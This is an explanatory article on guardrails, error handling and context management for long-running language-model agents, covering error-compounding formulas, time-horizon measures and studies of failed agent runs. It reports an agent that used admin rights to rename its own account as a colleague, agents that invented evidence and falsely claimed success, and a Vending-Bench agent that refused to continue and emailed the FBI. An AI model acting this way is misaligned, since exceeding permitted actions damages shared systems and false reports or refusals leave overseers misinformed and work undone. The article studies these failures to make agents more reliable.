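# Guardrails, error handling and context management for long-running LLM agents

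## What a long-running agent is, and what can go wrong in one

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it finishes the task or something stops it. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and companies use them for research, customer service and office work. A short task may take a handful of actions, but a long one can take hundreds or thousands, often with nobody watching, and one early mistake can spoil the work that follows. Engineers therefore limit what the model may do, add procedures for handling errors, and control what text the model sees at each step. Whether agents need all of this to be reliable depends partly on evidence and partly on how one defines "long", "reliable" and "need".

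### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message. Ordinary software around it, called the harness (some engineers say "scaffold"), does that work. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow the same basic pattern:

1. The harness builds the input. It puts together standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the surroundings such as the current folder, and the user's request.
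2. The model reads this input and produces output. On most rounds the output is a tool call, a structured request to run a program, query or service.
3. The harness runs the tool call and collects the result, which may be a list of files, a web page or an error message.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the history and sends the whole thing, now longer, back to the model.

The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call. Codex treats that message as the end of its turn. The basic loop doesn't check the message against the actual state of the work, so "done" means only that the model has stopped calling tools.

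Models process text as tokens, which are numbers that represent words or pieces of words. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in and produce in one call. Codex sends the full history with each request instead of relying on the server to store it, so the model's only information about the run is what the harness includes in the request. If a false statement enters the history, the harness sends it to the model again with every later request until something removes it.

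The history also keeps growing. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill its context window. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set threshold, and then continues the task. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) makes compaction a fixed phase of the loop and checks for overflow after each tool result.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part of the system that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run, how the system recovers from failures and when a run may stop. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses a similar breakdown to explain why a new harness can improve results when the model stays the same. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" to mean only the model and its prompting,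 while other papers include the harness, but under both definitions a test score measures the model and harness together.

### The renamed account

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company. The company has internal websites for code, files and chat, and a language model plays the agent's colleagues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) re-examines the released log of one run, in which the agent used Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

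The agent was logged into the chat as an administrator. With its second browser action, it opened the user management page. Seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name. It guessed an address for the repository, then one for the company wiki, and ran two web searches. None of this worked. It then opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as "Alex" and asked for the repository's address. After that, it answered all 81 prompts to continue by reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server running and the account still under the wrong name.

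The log shows that the agent renamed its own account, although Xu and colleagues describe it as renaming "another user" to create a shortcut. The run is old, and the best model they tested finished only 30.3% of the company's tasks. Current models are far stronger, so the episode doesn't indicate how often agents do this now. It is useful because the whole log is public and readers can follow the damage step by step.

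Engineers who study dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a deviation, an error is the wrong state that the fault produces, and a failure is the resulting departure from what the user asked for. Here the fault was the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. That decision produced an error in the chat system, a false entry in the list of users. After the agent messaged Mike Chen, there was a second error in its history, which wrongly indicated that Alex Turner had received the question. The failure was that the task ended with no repository and no server. Both errors were silent because the chat software had carried out the rename and delivered the message exactly as instructed.

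What counts as a failure depends on the specification, which Wang and colleagues write as

$$S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$$

where $G$ is the condition that must hold at the end, $I$ the conditions that must stay true throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of permitted actions and $B$ the budget. An agent completes the task if $G$ holds in the final state. It complies with policy only if, in addition, every action it took belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ and the conditions in $I$ held where they applied. An agent that cannot finish may still end safely, by stopping or handing over in a way the specification allows. The run in the simulated company managed none of these. Renaming an account was outside $\mathcal{A}$, and it would have been a breach even if the agent had gone on to get the repository and start the server.

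No single step ruined the run. The agent could have written to the wrong person even if it had left its account alone, and the directory would still have contained a false entry if it had written to the right one. Each of the 81 waiting turns was reasonable given the agent's belief that it had asked Alex Turner. The damage came from how the steps connected and from the agent never stopping to check. The evidence was on the screen, since the directory showed the duplicate name and the conversation header showed the wrong recipient. This pattern is common. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed.

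Wang and colleagues judged that three controls would have suited this run: a rule that forbids writes to the directory in a task that only needs to read it, a check of the recipient before sending, and a stall rule that calls for help after a certain number of identical waiting turns. The first would have protected the directory but not helped the agent reach the repository. The recipient check might have allowed the agent to complete the task. The stall rule would mainly have saved time and given someone else a chance to step in. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state would not have repaired the directory, because the false name was stored in the chat system, outside the agent. All this comes from reading the log; Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agent with the controls in place.

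### What makes a task long

People call a run "long" on the strength of at least four different quantities, and these often disagree.

The number of steps is the most obvious measure of length. In the run above, 81 of the 98 actions were reports of waiting, so the count mostly reflects the error. Wang and colleagues separate the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, and note that repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty.

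Running time is another measure of length. Twenty-two minutes is a long time for a computer program, but running time depends on how fast the model and its tools respond and is a poor guide to difficulty. It also doesn't track the volume of text. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens but require only simple decisions, whereas RE-Bench, which tests AI research work, sets time limits of up to eight hours.

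Side effects are the changes an action makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. The run was short by this measure, with only two side effects: the renamed account and the misdirected message. These mattered more than the other 96 actions. An agent that only reads, even if it reads ten thousand pages, may carry less risk than one that makes a single bank transfer.

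Human-equivalent length is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it in its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) describes the measure as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a human expert two hours. Readers often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

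No threshold on any of these scales cleanly separates long tasks from short ones. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) points out that agents controlling a physical or simulated body can break down after a few actions, while web agents remain robust at similar counts. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* treats a task as long when its token count exceeds the model's context window. That definition is practical for an engineer, but the same task is no longer long for a model with a big enough window.

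Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining a task as long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. "State" here covers the requirements still to satisfy, the actions already taken, the files produced and the facts discovered, as listed in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). The definition gives no number, and people will disagree about borderline cases, but it rightly excludes sets of independent tasks. METR observes that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complex system can't be split up that way, because each repair exposes a new problem that only makes sense in light of the earlier attempts.

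### The measures, and two versions of the claim

A *guardrail* is a check or limit outside the model's own judgement that can block, change or stop what the agent does. A harness rule that refuses all writes to the user directory is a guardrail. A sentence in the prompt asking the model not to rename accounts is not, since it works only if the model complies. (Industry usage is looser, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts guardrails among an agent's instructions as well as among the filters around it.)

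*Explicit error handling* means that the designers decide in advance what counts as a failed step and whether the harness then retries, makes a new plan, undoes the change, stops or calls a person. The bare loop only adds the error message to the history as text and leaves the model to interpret it.

*Context management* is the choice of what the model sees at each call. Its forms include compaction and a file of notes that the agent writes and reads back later. One reason for it is that the context window can fill up. Anthropic also reports that models recall information less accurately as the input grows, well before the window is full.

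A *human checkpoint* is a point where the run waits for a person to review or approve something. OpenAI recommends one when an agent exceeds its limit on retries or actions, and before sensitive or irreversible steps such as a large refund. Programmers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved state, a copy of the agent's progress from which a run can resume.

The claim that long-running agents need these measures has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that adding the measures, without changing the model, makes an agent finish more long tasks correctly or do less harm when it fails. This could be false for a particular measure. Compaction can drop a requirement that matters later, and a strict guardrail can block a legitimate action. Running the same model with and without a measure tests whether it helps.

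The strong version of the claim is that no agent can do a long task reliably without guardrails, error handling and context management. One counterexample would refute it, but what counts as one depends on how reliable the agent has to be. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very good for a research problem but useless for payroll. What counts also depends on what "without" means, since every agent has some harness, and products such as Codex compact their history automatically. The fairest baseline is probably the four-step loop with nothing added except a way to stop. A capable model in that loop might still reread the conversation header, notice the wrong name and write again to the right person. That would count against the strong claim, because the model would have corrected the mistake using only its own judgement, but it wouldn't affect the weak claim.

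Practitioners tend to switch between the two versions. OpenAI's guide calls guardrails "critical at every stage". Anthropic writes that long tasks "require specialized techniques" to get around the limits of the context window, but also writes in the same article that smarter models need less prescriptive engineering. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between model and harness among the field's open measurement problems. The usual argument for the strong version starts with the point, made in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, that even a small error rate per step compounds across steps that depend on one another.

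## How small error rates add up over a long task

The compounding argument is simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps and each step has the same chance $e$ of going wrong. Suppose also that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at any other, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent gets one step right with probability $1-e$, two in a row with probability $(1-e)^2$, and the whole task with probability

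$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per step, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that the success rate drops below 50% at 69 steps. At 500 steps, it is 0.7%.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its success rate falls to some level $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this version to argue, optimistically, that small gains in single-step accuracy make much longer tasks possible. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a benchmark of short tasks. But it raises the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% from 69 to 693.

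### Adding repair

The formula leaves out recovery, and agents do sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. Let $d$ be the share of errors that the agent or its harness detects, and $r$ the share of detected errors that it then repairs before they do damage. The share of all errors repaired is $dr$. The residual error rate, meaning the share of steps that go wrong and stay wrong, is therefore

$$e_{\text{res}} = e(1-dr)$$

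and the chance of success becomes $(1-e_{\text{res}})^n$. For a 500-step task with an error rate of 1%, repair makes an enormous difference:

| Share of errors repaired ($dr$) | Residual error rate | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 95% |

The detection and repair rates multiply, so both have to be high. Reaching $dr = 0.9$ takes about 95% on each, and reaching 0.99 takes about 99.5% on each. An agent that detects only half of its errors can succeed at most 8% of the time on this task, even if it repairs every error it detects. If one error in ten is silent, meaning that no check can detect it, the success rate can't exceed 61%.

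Checks can also introduce errors. Suppose $dr$ is 0.9, but once in every thousand steps a false alarm leads the agent to break a correct step while trying to fix it. The residual error rate doubles to 0.2%, and success falls from 61% to 37%.

The arithmetic supports the claim that error handling can make agents more reliable, but it doesn't show that error handling is necessary. A 95% chance of finishing 500 steps requires an uncorrected error rate of about 0.01% per step. An agent could reach that rate by correcting its mistakes, or by using a model that makes only one mistake in 10,000 steps.

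### Converting between horizons

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so it is hard to say what $e$ is for a given agent. METR's time horizon avoids the problem by measuring whole tasks in human working time. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, carried the compounding formula over to that scale. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate: for each minute a human would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, provided it hasn't failed already. Success then declines with task length the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life:

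$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h \cdot \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) shortens the horizon by roughly a factor of ten.

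METR fits a logistic curve instead, which leads to a different conversion:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The term in brackets is the odds of failure, 1/4 at 80% success and 1/99 at 99%. The slope $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or 0.87 in this formula's units. At that slope, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the half-life model somewhat overestimates the horizon even at 80%.

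In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in favor of a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. Its shape parameter $k$ lets the hazard fall ($k<1$) or rise ($k>1$) as a task goes on. Fits to METR's data put $k$ at around 0.6 for most models.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how far the curves diverge. METR's report on the model, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply $\beta \approx 0.81$ and a Weibull curve with $k \approx 0.67$, while the half-life model uses only the 50% figure.

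| Success rate | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 29 s | 14 s |

At a 99% success rate, the half-life model gives a time horizon four times as long as the logistic formula. The Weibull horizon is half the logistic one, and Ord cites a case in which it is twenty times shorter. METR's data aren't enough to tell which is right, because the logistic and Weibull curves fit about equally well over the range the data cover.

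All of the 99% figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The logistic curve also lets results on short tasks affect the estimates for long ones. METR tested this by changing the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Removing that handful of failures made the curve steeper, so the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

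A model with even a 0.5% chance of failing a trivial task has no 99.9% horizon at any length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. A formula that treats every doubling of length alike therefore cannot be quite right.

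### Whether one error makes the next more likely

The compounding formula also assumes that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

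All but the smallest models were near-perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Their accuracy fell as the run went on, but a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result.

The decline might come from the length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the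 share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. The experiment is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers planted the earlier errors themselves.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, apparently because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Cutting the history down to the last few turns also helped the models that didn't reason, though this works only because a running total depends on nothing but the previous value. Telling models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, because the rechecking used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

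Sinha and colleagues then gave reasoning models the whole list of words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. Under the compounding formula, that corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step produces a fivefold difference in length.

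Adding numbers is very different from office work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they acknowledge that deciding whether a step in such a run was correct is subjective.

Newer models still seem susceptible, though less uniformly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers in earlier turns can lead models to make mistakes on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. On spatial puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy on each problem after two planted errors was barely correlated with its accuracy without them (0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73), which suggests that the errors affected these models less. However, a correlation doesn't show how far accuracy dropped, and stronger models have come out since.

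*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that putting a "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question, although the conversation included no request for consistency. This happened in open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The effect applies to both right and wrong answers, so it could help an agent after correct steps and hurt it after errors.

The same clustering appears on a larger scale in logs of agents at work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software engineering agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For computer-use agents, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference is probably due to task difficulty, since hard stretches produce several errors in a row regardless of the model's history. Wang and colleagues raise the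 same caution about most of the evidence from logs.

When errors cluster, more long runs finish without any, but a run that goes wrong tends to go badly wrong. With the software engineering figures, about 4.8% of steps go wrong, averaged over many steps. If those errors were independent, 9% of 50-step runs would contain none. Because they cluster, a run that starts well has a 22% chance of staying flawless. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey of the field that runs tend to turn out either fine or disastrous, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict what makes a run fail.

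The compounding formula can greatly underestimate how often agents complete whole workflows. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on segments of software workflows, individually and in chains. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all the models tested, the predicted and actual completion rates nearly matched for two-segment chains (84.3% and 84.4%) but differed widely for 20-segment chains (41.4% and 74.4%). Part of the gap comes from the grading, since the benchmark checks only a chain's final result and the earlier results that later segments depend on. Real tasks are often similar, and a mistake may never matter if nothing later depends on it.

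Task length can also change the error rate directly. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic where each result feeds into the next. When the task was 24 steps long, 697 of 800 runs got every step right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, only 573 of 800 runs got all 24 right. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task, at 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, even though its lists grew by only 144 tokens, and for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b.

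When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting up a long job may therefore lower the error rate itself, but something has to verify the value passed on at the split.

### Running the same task again

Ord's revised view is that the hazard declines over a task, which would mean that an agent that has survived the first hours is less likely to fail in the next. But METR's curves compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard is constant within each task. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half would complete 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict 4% success at ten hours, but the agent would complete 25%, because nearly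 all its successes would come from the easier half.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper. Zhao has since proved that if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. GPT-5's ratio is 0.18, so its curve doesn't show which of the three applies.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. METR ran GPT-5 several times on each of its tasks. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to the model's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed,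 compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

Zhao found no evidence in the repeated runs that the hazard falls as a task progresses. In METR's newer data, the estimated hazard rose during tasks for nine of ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, an assumption that failed in the arithmetic experiment. It is still unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a long run.

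The split into thirds has a more practical consequence for retrying. If an agent has probability $p$ of completing a particular task, and its attempts are independent, then at least one of $m$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If every task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would raise the success rate to 87.5%. If instead a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have a 50% chance, the average for one attempt is still 50%, but three attempts raise it only to 62.5%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67%. Retries help only the tasks with mixed results, and even then only if the agent can recognise which attempt succeeded and the failed attempts do no lasting damage.

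"Always" here means in every METR run, usually six to eight per task. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task would fail six times in a row about half the time, so it would probably complete some of the apparently hopeless tasks if given enough attempts. For the others, it needs something it didn't have before, such as missing information, another tool, a different plan or a stronger model.

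## Where long runs go wrong

Reading the log of a failed run is the most direct way to find out what the agent was missing. Researchers have now done this for thousands of runs, looking for where each one went wrong and for anything that could have helped it recover.

### Early faults, late symptoms

Wang and colleagues, who re-examined the renamed-account run, also studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Almost all came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Twenty-nine of the runs used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 used CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of "experts" for each question. Both systems are older and ran on models much weaker than today's.

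Anthropic's Claude read each log in full and looked for the earliest mistake that led to the final failure. No human has checked its annotations directly. However, Who&When includes human labels for the mistake that decided each run, and Claude's choice was within one step of the label in 59% of cases. Where they differed, Claude usually picked an earlier step, often because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that an agent acted on at the labelled step.

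The fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first corrupted the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in software work, with a larger sample and human review. They collected runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 command-line tasks. Each model worked in three harnesses. Of 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed every failed run.

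For each failure, they marked the decisive error, the point of no return and the first visible sign of trouble. The point of no return is the step after which the agent never recovered, even if it could have. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no return by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

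In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. GPT-5 took the lack of output to mean it had worked, and wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first sign of a problem came at step 23, when GPT-5 tried to save its work and the version-control command failed because the folder wasn't a repository.

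Faults appear early in Wang and colleagues' study partly because, when a run contained several, they recorded the earliest one that mattered. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure, so preventing the first might not have saved the run.

### Evidence the agents didn't use

In 57.9% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent already had the information it needed, or could easily have checked it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. Missing knowledge or skill explains another 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment explain 9.4%. The most common single cause was acting on an unchecked assumption (30.7%). Forgetting or ignoring a stated requirement accounted for 14.9%.

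Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed with an error that `sudo` couldn't be found, which meant only that the program wasn't installed. Gemini misread the error as a lack of permission to create the folder and built it somewhere else.

Wang and colleagues found much the same in their runs. In 42%, the agent had enough information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. Some agents passed a placeholder to a tool where a real password or file path belonged, and the tool reported success.

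As noted earlier, 72% of these logs contained warning signs. In 88% of those runs, the agents did nothing about them. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the signs, and in 19 runs one of the agents acknowledged them and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Zhao and colleagues found error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in 37% of the failed ones. Some of that difference comes from the measurement, because agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so success usually depended on repairing mistakes.

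Evidence is also easier to spot when the reader knows that the run failed. Zhao and colleagues tested how well a model does without that knowledge by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asking whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point, and it rarely raised an alarm before then. It caught only 18.2% when it was given just the task's name instead of the task's requirements.

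### Responses that leave the error in place

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Agents responded to errors in 34 runs, including some where nothing had been clearly flagged. They usually retried or made a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Magentic-One's orchestrator, for instance, often noticed that its agents were stuck in a loop and gave them a new plan. The plan changed the next action but didn't correct the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

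That result is less bad than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs. A run in which a response removed the error would probably have succeeded and so been excluded. Their data show what failed repairs have in common, but not how often repair works.

Failed repairs also waste many steps. After the point of no return, only 18% of the failed coding runs stopped quickly. In 24%, the agent detected an error but kept fixing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones took 12, which suggests that an agent should recheck its diagnosis when a repair runs long.

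In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence. This mostly began at or after the point of no return, so it was usually a consequence of the failure and not its cause. An agent's report that it has finished is therefore least reliable in failed runs, where people especially need an accurate one.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, and they expected a restored agent to repeat it. They based this on the logs, and a model might choose differently the second time. No run in the sample changed an outside system, so restoring would probably help less often in runs with side effects, such as the renamed account.

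### Crashes that look like agent errors

Some failures had little to do with the agents' reasoning. In 26 of Who&When's 58 hand-built Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which then crashed. In 25 of these runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, most often the web-browsing agent.

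This is the study's firmest result, because Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the text of all 184 logs rather than relying on Claude's annotations. None of the collection's 126 automatically generated runs had the problem. Researchers use Who&When to test methods that identify which agent caused a failure, so a method can score well by blaming the web browser for a crash in the orchestrator. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily have prevented these failures, and the harness should have reported the crash instead of producing an answer.

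Studies that exclude crashed runs can miss this kind of fault. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems. They excluded these runs because they wanted to study the agents' behaviour, so their figure of 9.4% for environmental causes leaves out many of the ways surrounding software can stop an agent.

### One bad step or gradual drift

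Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, argues that agents drift off course gradually and that the middle of the run is the best time to intervene. If most failures instead start with an early mistake, checks should concentrate on the opening steps.

Lee used logs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. In 22.5% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain these mixed results, because both stayed the same across attempts.

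For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. If $C$ is that list and $T$ is the set of tools in a particular run, then the run's score is

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

The score is 1 when the two sets match, and it falls when the agent skips a usual tool or adds an unusual one. To avoid circularity, Lee left out runs by related models when making the list. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The gap was not statistically detectable 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through, and it was only small at 75%. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%.

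Tool choices diverge late in Lee's data, but the agent's understanding of the task may have gone wrong earlier, because Lee's score counts only the names of the tools. GPT-5 could have built its website in the right folder with the same tools, so the score would have missed its mistake. A false belief may lead to unusual tool calls only later, when the agent tries to work around the resulting problems. The tasks also take only about 20 turns on average, so there are about two calls to compare at the 10% mark.

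Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee calculated this figure without testing it experimentally, and assumed that a restarted run would match the tool use of successful ones. Unusual tool use may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, in which case steering the agent back to the usual tools wouldn't help much. The method also requires several successful runs of the same task, so it only suits work that agents do repeatedly.

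### Derailment in a simple business

Long runs can fail even when every decision is easy. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email and told a second agent what to put in the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried the task reached $844 in five hours. But every model had runs that derailed, and in Sonnet's worst run it made no sales and ended with $476.

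The derailed runs usually started with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. When that date came, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not until later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In one such run, Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account each day, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. Whenever the harness prompted it to continue, it refused, saying the business no longer existed. In another run, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run, but hundreds of messages later it found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to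 restock, and resumed selling.

A full context window doesn't explain these failures. The harness gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents given 60,000 tokens of history did worse than agents given less.

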